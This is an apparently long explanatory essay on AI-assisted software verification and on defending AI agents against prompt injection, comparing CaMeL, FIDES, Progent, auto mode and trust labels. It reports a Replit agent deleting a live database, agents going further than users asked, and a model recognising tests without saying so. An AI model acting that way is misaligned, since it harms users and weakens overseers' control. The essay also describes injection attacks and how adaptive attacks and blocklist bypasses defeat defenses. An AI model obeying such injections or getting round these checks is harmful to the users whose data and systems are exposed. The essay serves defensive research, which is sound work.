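OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. That is 900 times as many as seL4's proof had in 2009. No group of human specialists could have written them in a reasonable time, though line counts are a poor measure of difficulty and each of these proofs establishes much less than seL4's. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

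Using language models to write proofs relieves the shortage of people who can. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that the task suits language models because the proof checker rejects any false step and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to trust the model. Changing verified software should also take less work, since a model could repair a broken proof while the developers carry on working. That would remove one of the main objections to verifying software that changes every week.

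Choosing what to prove is still difficult. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but the Anthropic project supports their argument. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, so the researchers could generate the statements to prove automatically. But an image library that turned every photograph black could still meet that requirement. Someone has to define the right answer before anyone can prove that a program gives it. Claude did this kind of proof for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, using the definition in a published standard. Most software and most tasks that people give to AI agents have no such standard.

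The proofs also depend on a model of the computer. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified version of Linux. Most phones and PCs use Arm or x86 processors, so their program files are different and the proofs do not cover them. For now, ordinary users benefit mainly from the bug fixes, which apply to every processor. To make the proofs part of a default, someone would have to produce them for the versions people install and repeat the work at each release.

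A cheaper proof also doesn't give seL4 the applications and trained engineers it lacks. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist at Kry10, wrote in his abstract for the 2026 conference that AI is making verification easier to adopt. He still thinks wider use depends far less on stronger proofs than on better tools and on helping customers through real deployments. His company sells a system built on seL4, so he has a commercial reason to stress support, but he also deals with customers who turn the system down.

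## Testing a protection for AI agents before relying on it

Most AI agent tasks are too loosely defined for developers to prove that a defense against prompt injection works, so they rely mainly on tests. Many defenses looked nearly perfect until someone designed attacks specifically to defeat them.

### Two families of defense

Some defenses depend on a model's judgment to keep an agent from following an attacker's instructions. Developers can train the agent's model on known attacks, put markers around outside text, or repeat the user's request after that text. They can also add a classifier, a second model that filters out injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of training its own models, warns that a model trained on a limited set of handwritten attacks may not resist new ones.

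An attacker can also keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

External enforcement puts ordinary software between the model and its tools. The software checks each tool call against a policy and refuses any call that breaks it. An injection may still fool the model, but the agent can do only what the policy allows.

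### CaMeL on one task

Researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a strict form of external enforcement, in March 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates CaMeL's design with a small task in which a user wants an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text. It turns the request into a three-line program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
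2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the channel's messages in a variable and labels them with their source and the people who may read them.
3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can return only an email address. The address keeps the "untrusted" label of the messages it came from.
4. Before the third line, the interpreter runs the policy for sending messages. This is a short function that takes the tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

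Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the whole conversation. The privileged model never reads the post, so the program stays the same. The quarantined model reads it but cannot send anything. At most, the stranger can make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob.

The policy determines whether the message is sent. If it forbids untrusted recipients, the interpreter blocks the message, but it would also block a message to Bob's real address unless the user approved it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example policy that requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient taken from an email. Under that policy, the stranger could receive the message but could not change its wording.

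CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add steps to the program and that every tool call passes the policy check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such designs assume the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request breaks that assumption.

The guarantee also does not cover several kinds of harm. An injection can still produce a misleading summary, which CaMeL was not designed to prevent. Its designers also showed that information can leak indirectly, for example when an attacker causes an error and watches whether the program stops. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of attacks that injected false data succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode, and none succeeded against a strict mode that also tracks indirect influence.

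The usual test for these defenses is *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated applications with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases that each pair a task with an injection. According to Narisetty and colleagues, no injection covered by CaMeL's assumptions succeeded. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

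*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) still describes CaMeL as an academic prototype. The paper's list of work needed for production includes a machine-checked proof that secrets cannot leak, a simpler language for CaMeL's programs, and protection against leaks through timing.

### How FIDES and Progent differ

CaMeL fixes its program before the agent reads anything, which is awkward when the next step depends on what an email contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the model reads the contents, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted and from then on blocks actions with serious consequences.

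Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and returns only "yes" or "no" to the main model. An attacker may be able to change that answer but cannot fit an instruction into it, so the policy can let the agent act on the answer. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details, and the main model passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

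FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive text based on both.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections in AgentDojo succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that none was real.) The labeling weakens this result, because Costa and colleagues labeled a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. Someone who deploys an agent has to choose the labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

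*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, without using labels, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent applies a change automatically only if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. Otherwise, somebody has to approve it. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies, so an attacker cannot change the result with persuasive text.

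In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read emails and post to Slack, and the user has to approve both.
3. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent limits Slack messages to that name without asking.
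4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model that writes the rules, permission to send email is new, so the user can refuse it.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when the researchers simulated a careless user who approved every request. With a careful reviewer, no attack succeeded. Progent also works alongside training, reducing attack success against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

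Progent is easier to add because it can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, but it has less information about the data. If an attacker has changed the account number on a bill that the user asked the agent to pay, the payment may satisfy every rule. CaMeL or FIDES could use the number's label to identify that it came from an untrusted file.

### Static and adaptive tests

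A static test uses a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defense, or learns from its responses, and changes the attack to get past it. The first stack canary would have passed a static test but failed an adaptive one, because its value was constant.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) used attacks adapted to each defense to test twelve published defenses, most of which had originally let almost no attacks through. The researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, developed attacks using automated search, machine learning and a public contest with more than 500 participants. Against most of the twelve defenses, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defenses that relied on extra prompting, the attack success rate rose from about 1% in a static test to over 95% in the adaptive tests.

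All twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on prompting, training or filtering, and some were meant to stop users from misusing a model rather than to stop prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave the attacker a great deal of computing power, so their results do not show how little an attacker would need to break each defense.

Later work suggests that a modest budget is often enough. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automatic attacker whose only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded, with no access to the model or the defense. They tested it against five defenses that had stopped nearly all static attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent. It succeeded more often than the static attacks had against every defense except Progent. One classifier that had blocked every static attack missed 28% of the new ones. Attacks succeeded far more often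 when the user had named no particular action, as in "deal with my emails".

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion, though it tested whether models leak secrets rather than how they use tools. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked the secrets. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked none in 15,000 attacks. This result may not carry over to agents that use tools, because recognizing a known secret in a reply is much easier than deciding whether a user wanted an email sent.

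### Adaptive tests of external enforcement

Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that confidence in external enforcement rested on the same kind of evidence that had misled people about the twelve broken defenses. They claim in their abstract that every external enforcement system had faced only static tests. They are more careful in the body of the paper, because Progent's developers had already tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes its rules. Those attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

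The team then ran its own test of Progent. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. The researchers took eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every injection for its environment, and ran the whole set three times. Their adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the task, to try to get the model writing the rules to permit it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

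| Environment | No defense, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This result is encouraging because the attack targeted the only part of Progent that depends on a model's judgment, yet did no better on average than the static attack. The three runs also gave similar results.

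There are several reasons not to consider the matter settled:

- The attack may simply have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording meant to reassure the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey.
- They used only one attack template. They did not try attacks that use only tools the policy already allows, which are probably the most serious threat to Progent.
- The small model ignored every injection in the workspace tasks even without a defense, so only two environments provide any evidence. For those two, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.
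- They tested only Progent. CaMeL and FIDES check different things and may have different weaknesses.

The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which is building security tools based on external enforcement, but they state most of these limits themselves. AutoDojo provides separate evidence in Progent's favor, but neither test used an attacker with the knowledge and computing power that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

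A more recent result is less favorable. *INFUSE* (October 2026) tested agents that work through a shell, the command line of an operating system. The researchers adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to shell commands and ran both with five models. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success, while a defense inside the model did. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, and their version of CaMeL left out the original's interpreter and quarantined model.

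The shell may explain much of the result. A rule for a "send email" tool can name the permitted recipients, but a shell can do almost anything, often in many ways. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. Anyone protecting a coding agent should therefore not rely on results from AgentDojo, where each tool has a narrow purpose.

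Rashidi also found that researchers almost never compare isolation, which limits what an agent's programs can reach, with permission rules on the same benchmark. Every enforcement system in his review relies on its policy being written correctly.

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for a fuller test. Someone evaluating a product could use it as a list of demands:

1. Give the attacker the policy and a description of the defense.
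2. Let the attacker improve the attack against the running system, not a copy without the defense.
3. Include attempts to get the wrong label onto data, to persuade the user to approve a harmful action, and to leak information indirectly.
4. Report attack success together with the tasks completed, the number of approval requests and the extra computing cost.

### The older adoption tests, applied to agents

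The tests that compiler and kernel maintainers applied to older protections have counterparts for agents.

| Older test | Counterpart for an agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Tasks the agent no longer completes, plus extra model calls and tokens | Progent on the small model: completed tasks fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, with about 15 times as many model calls |
| False alarms | Needless refusals and requests for approval | 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval |
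| Changes to source code | Rebuilding the agent | CaMeL and FIDES replace the part that plans; Progent can run beside it |
| Unmodified libraries | Tools without labels or rules | Progent's separate program cannot see tools built into the agent |

Lost tasks matter more than lost time because an agent that cannot finish a task leaves the work to the user, whereas a program with a canary still does its job a little later. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently took more time and tokens.

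The choice of baseline can hide how many tasks a protection stops an agent from completing. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent had the same policy checks. Across AgentDojo's four environments, the basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. FIDES is thus a better way to enforce the policies, but it still completed far fewer tasks than the agent without checks. Some of the lost tasks were unsafe by design, such as several banking tasks that tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file.

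Better models reduce the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Progent's developers saw little or no loss with GPT-4o, whereas Narisetty and colleagues saw a large one with their small model. All these losses were measured with models that are now more than a year and a half old, so a current agent might lose fewer tasks.

Defenses tend to reduce an agent's usefulness more on harder tasks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defense that holds the agent to its first plan loses little there. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require a change of plan and take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer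 of these tasks because it depends on its initial plan. Progent also did much worse, because it is hard to write accurate rules for a large set of tools. Some classifiers blocked so many helpful instructions that the agent could do almost nothing. Li and colleagues concluded that nearly all the defenses they tested were far from ready for real use.

Approval requests also burden users, even when the requests are justified. Progent's 6% is a share of policy updates, not of tasks, so a long task could bring several requests. People who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. A test should therefore count the requests per task and check whether real users refuse the harmful ones.

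Unlabeled tools resemble the unprotected libraries that caused trouble for bounds checking and control-flow integrity. When a developer connects a new tool, someone has to label which of its results an outsider could have written, and the system needs a default in case nobody does. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted is safe but may block legitimate work, while trusting it keeps the agent running but leaves a gap the user cannot see. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES trusts data when a developer forgets the label.

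## What agent frameworks ship, and what they leave out

Until 2026, the protections that companies shipped with their AI agents were mostly different from the ones researchers were designing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 59 papers with 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. It sorts the protections into five categories, counting only those that involve a person, even if the person just describes the task.

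| Category | Example | Papers | Products | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can change files only in the project folder | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a shell command | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies | A rule lets the agent read files in one project only | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labels | FIDES marks an email as untrusted | 8 | 0 | 0 |
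| Intent checks | In Task Shield, a language model judges whether each tool call serves the user's request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The counts include protections that a product offers, whether or not they are on by default. The figure for written policies also looks too high. The detailed list behind it has 14 entries, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, another coding tool, so it names only 11 products. That error is too small to affect the contrast with the last two rows.

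Written policies vary widely in strength. Claude Code and Cursor let users write rules in plain English but rely on the agent's own model to follow them, so a successful prompt injection can also override the rules. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has rules in a fixed format that ordinary software enforces. People who can't write configuration files tend to end up with the weaker, plain-English rules.

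Wang and colleagues think products rely on people because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out information that no model can supply, such as which files the user would mind losing. A model that checks another model may also be vulnerable to the same injection. They doubt that effort explains the absence of trust labels, since nobody had adopted the low-effort versions either. They suggest instead that users can judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think about where data came from. Intent checks require no user input, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a protection users don't see is hard to sell and its refusals are hard to explain. They acknowledge that nobody has tested either idea.

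A simpler explanation for the missing labels is that companies had little time to add them. Costa and colleagues published FIDES in May 2025, 11 months before the survey's cutoff. GCC took more than eight years to include the stack canary, so finding no labels after 11 months is weak evidence that companies had rejected them.

### Approval fatigue

A single task, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can produce dozens of approval requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these requests may create only an "illusion of oversight" if people click through them.

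Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

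CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

Wang and colleagues compare approvals with browser security warnings and state that users click through more than 90% of them, but the paper they cite for this is about alarms shown to security analysts. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) gives a click-through rate of 70.2% for Chrome's warnings, from a 2013 study.

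Users also avoid approval requests by granting permanent permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because the command can run any Python program.

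Wang and colleagues found only two products with any way to narrow these permissions later, OpenClaw and the administrator's version of Cursor's settings. Codex avoids the problem in one situation. When a user overrides its automatic reviewer's refusal, the permission covers only that exact action and one retry, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

### Checking the two zeros

Products now exist in both of the categories where the survey found none.

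| Product | Protection | First announced | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's agent | Intent check | December 2025 | Part of the auto browse feature |
| Claude Code | Intent check (auto mode) | March 2026 | Default on most plans |
| Codex | Intent check (Auto-review) | April 2026 | Opt-in as of May 2026 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Trust labels | May 2026 | Experimental, opt-in |
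| GitHub Copilot CLI | Trust labels | By December 2026 | Experimental, opt-in |

The count of zero for intent checks was already out of date in April. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. This model receives a description of the action but no web content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent has to plan again. The design was partly inspired by CaMeL, which Google DeepMind had published nine months earlier. CaMeL applies fixed rules, however, while Chrome's check relies on a model's judgment. Google Cloud describes the check as part of auto browse, so it is apparently on by default for people who use that feature. Chrome is not among the products that Wang and colleagues name.

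Google also shipped a reduced version of a second protection. The full design has one list of websites the agent may only read and another of websites where it may also click and type. The first release included only the second list.

Claude Code's auto mode began as a preview for one type of business customer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing code in the project. A second model judges the rest, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address, the second model doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask for this.

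Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, less than five months after the preview. Enterprise customers and developers who paid through the API still had to opt in. Anthropic's current manual, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for recent versions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, of which the March version caught 83%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This supports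 Wang and colleagues' point about vague requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injections, with ten attempts at each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the permission checks were off, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older Claude model rather than against auto mode, so this was not the kind of adaptive test that defeated twelve published defenses in 2025.

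In Codex, a second agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area set by the operating system. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

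With Codex CLI's auto-review subagent, a user had three interruptions instead of the 720 that approving actions by hand would have caused. OpenAI's testers sometimes misled the subagent into approving harmful commands, and the company does not present it as a guarantee. In May 2026, approval requests still went to the user by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*).

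### Trust labels are available but off

The survey's count of zero for trust labels was out of date within a few weeks of its cutoff. On May 20, 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES went from paper to opt-in feature in about 12 months.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with a hidden request for the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment.

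1. The agent reads the report, which the framework labels "untrusted" and "public".
2. The model falls for the request and reads the password file. The framework allows this but labels the contents "private".
3. The model tries to post a comment. The developer has marked the comment tool as accepting public data only, so the framework blocks the call or asks the user.

As in the research version, reading one untrusted report makes the whole conversation untrusted, which can block legitimate work unless the developer removes that report.

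In this design the developer of each tool assigns the labels, and the user sees at most an approval request. That weakens Wang and colleagues' suggestion that labels failed because users don't think in those terms. The harder problem is that several groups have to do some work before labels are useful. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes what has to change:

- Tools have to return labels with their results. GitHub's tool server can do this if the user adds a setting.
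- The agent framework has to carry labels from one call to the next and check them. GitHub Copilot CLI does so behind an experimental switch, but only for some of GitHub's own tools.
- The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, needs an agreed format for labels. Microsoft plans to work on a proposal with the protocol's community.

Microsoft has also published a gateway that adds labels to the results of existing tools. For each tool, somebody has to define the format of its results, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. Fedora had a similar problem with unmarked libraries when it adopted shadow stacks.

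### Three faster routes into products

Coding agents could reuse sandboxes that operating systems already had. Vaughan reports in *Out-of-Band Prompt Injection Defences* that OpenAI's Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and seccomp on Linux, and restricted tokens on Windows. Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007, and Linux gained seccomp's filters in 2012 and Landlock in 2021. OpenAI therefore had to choose settings and connect existing parts, but didn't have to persuade kernel developers to accept new code.

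According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox is on by default, with network access off. Claude Code has an optional sandbox built on Seatbelt and the Linux tool Bubblewrap. The cloud agents Manus and Devin work in isolated environments from the start. Aider, an open-source coding agent, had no sandbox at the time of the survey.

A sandbox can reduce approval requests by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure that Wang and colleagues cite. But it needs new settings whenever the agent gets a new capability, and tasks that need the network don't work inside it. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users frustrated by these limits switched to a mode with no sandbox at all. A strict default can therefore leave some users with less protection than a looser default they would have kept.

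OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training reached a product in about three months. In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which describes how to train a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text that a tool returns. That July, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, its first model trained this way. Because the training is part of the model, users didn't have to turn anything on. The Frontier Model Forum now lists instruction hierarchies, along with software controls outside the model, among the practices of some developers.

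Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal state as well as its output, have followed a similar route at Anthropic. One of them translates activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, into readable text. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, reports that during Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool found signs that the model recognized a test without mentioning it. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company now runs monitors based on such tools in production. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

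OpenAI and Anthropic each controlled both the model and the product, much as Microsoft controlled both its compiler and Windows when it added canaries.

### Incidents and official guidance

At least one incident changed a default. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during development work. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Anthropic, by contrast, justified Claude Code's new default mainly by citing its evidence on approval fatigue.

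Some flaws were in the protections themselves. Rashidi describes two in Claude Code, both since fixed. One could let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust it, and the other could leak the user's Anthropic access keys at the same stage. At the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, participants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed a model's output and attacks that needed an unsafe mode.

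The Forum refers developers to general security frameworks for official guidance on infrastructure, including several from NIST, the US standards institute. It considers these frameworks still relevant but notes that they were not designed for agents. The Forum also recommends asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, which interrupts people less often than asking about every command.

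### Why so little of the research has shipped

Wang and colleagues think researchers have concentrated on the wrong mechanisms and should work more on those that products already use, such as approval requests that appear only for risky actions. One prototype of this kind, RTBAS, stopped every targeted attack in its developers' tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, yet none of the 21 products had adopted it. Wang and colleagues also treat the products' reliance on people as a lesson from long experience. That argument is weaker now that, on most plans, Claude Code lets a model decide by default.

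A second diagnosis is that research does too little to turn ideas into usable defenses. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defenses. At security conferences, attack papers outnumbered defense papers by more than two to one. Zhang argues that one successful attack is enough for a paper, while a defense has to withstand every attack reviewers can think of. Universities are also better placed to show that a system is vulnerable than to maintain a protection in a product. Rashidi noted a lack of shared benchmarks, which also leaves product teams with little basis for choosing a protection.

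Zhang's survey found 13 papers on trust labels and intent checks but no products with either. A shortage of papers was therefore not the immediate obstacle, and the count doesn't show that more defense papers would lead to more protection. The evidence better fits obstacles in maintenance and integration, especially for labels.

Companies may also be investing too little. Wang and colleagues reject this, and Zhang points out that outsiders can't easily tell, because companies often keep their defenses private. Anthropic, at least, paid for a large study and two sets of outside tests before it changed Claude Code's default. It had a commercial reason to, since auto mode lets customers leave the agent working for longer. Labels could reduce interruptions too, but no single company can add them to everyone else's tools.

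## Estimating when an agent protection will become a default

A product team can add a sandbox to its own agent without asking anyone, but trust labels require work from companies that don't answer to each other. The older protections differed in the same way. OpenBSD's developers controlled their whole system and turned on ASLR within 28 months, while position-independent executables (PIE) took about 14 years to become a Fedora default, partly because so many people had packages to fix. An estimate should therefore start with who has to change something:

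1. Name the protection, the product and the milestone.
2. Choose past cases in which the same kind of people had to act: one vendor, the maintainers of a shared upstream project, or everyone who makes a component.
3. Add the lag in each case to the date of the new protection's first public paper or code.
4. Adjust the result, and write down the reason for each adjustment.
5. List the events that would move the estimate, with dates for checking them where possible.

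The dates this method produces are illustrative. They come from a handful of protections that succeeded, and nobody knows their margin of error. Writing down the steps at least lets others see which case an estimate rests on and dispute it.

### Two protections that one vendor can ship

The lag for a sandbox is better counted from its first public version in the product than from the first publication of its operating-system parts, which are years old. Aider, the open-source coding agent, had no sandbox in April 2026. Suppose its developers released an optional one in January 2027. Claude Code's auto mode, another protection that one vendor controlled, went from preview to default in under five months, and the same lag would make Aider's sandbox a default by June 2027. But a strict sandbox blocks tasks that need the network, and some Codex users turned theirs off for that reason, so it would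 be sensible to allow a few more months for exceptions, which moves the estimate to the second half of 2027.

A vendor can add substantial protections on its own, without toolmakers having to change anything. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes one such design, in which agents run in a dedicated container with a firewall between them and the internet. They reach their tools through a gateway in a separate container, and the model through a proxy. GitHub was concerned that an agent with a shell could read passwords and keys, then post them in a public comment.

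For model training, the milestone is the first released model trained with the method. A fairly safe estimate is that the company that invented the method will reach it within a year of publication. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy took three months from paper to product, and at that pace a method published in December 2026 would ship in March 2027. Most methods will probably take longer, since a company may publish only after it has decided to use a method. A release also doesn't show that the training stops attacks, only that it shipped.

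### Data labels: three milestones

Google DeepMind published CaMeL and its data labels in March 2025. These labels could become a default in at least three senses, each with different precedents.

| Milestone for labels | Past case | Lag | Date, counted from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default in one vendor's agent | ASLR in OpenBSD | 2 years 4 months | July 2027 |
| On by default in one vendor's agent | Stack canaries in OpenBSD | 5 years 4 months | July 2030 |
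| Available in a shared upstream project | Stack canaries in GCC | 8 years 2 months | May 2033 |
| Available in a shared upstream project | Control-flow integrity in production compilers | About 9 years | 2034 |
| On by default across other companies' tools | Shadow stacks in Fedora | Nearly 11 years | Early 2036 |
| On by default across other companies' tools | PIE in Fedora | About 14 years | 2039 |

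The answers are 12 years apart, so the choice of case matters more than any later adjustment. "Available" is also a weak milestone, because GCC offered canaries as an option that others had to turn on, and hardly anyone used its version of control-flow integrity.

Fedora's shadow stack is the closest match for the last milestone, because a single unmarked library leaves a program without the protection. Its lag includes about four years in which Intel designed and made the processors. Labels need no new hardware, so subtracting those years is reasonable and moves the estimate from early 2036 to early 2032.

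### How close one vendor is

GitHub already uses labels in its agentic workflows, which are automated jobs that an agent carries out on a code repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes "guards", programs that are each designed to label data from one source. The guard for GitHub marks a review comment from a project collaborator as "approved" and a change already in the main branch as "merged".

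Suppose a stranger files a bug report containing hidden instructions, and the workflow's minimum level is "approved". According to GitHub's documentation, the gateway removes anything below the minimum before the model receives it, and logs what it removed. But an agent that sorts strangers' bug reports would have nothing to read at that setting, so its developer would have to lower the level.

When an agent writes, the destination must have every secrecy tag the agent has, so an agent with a private repository's tag cannot post to a public page.

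GitHub could build all this because it runs the repositories, the tool server, the gateway and the workflows. It has already reached the first milestone if the definition counts filtering a company's own content, and if a workflow gets a minimum level when its developer sets none. If the definition also requires the labels to follow data through other companies' tools, the milestone is still some way off.

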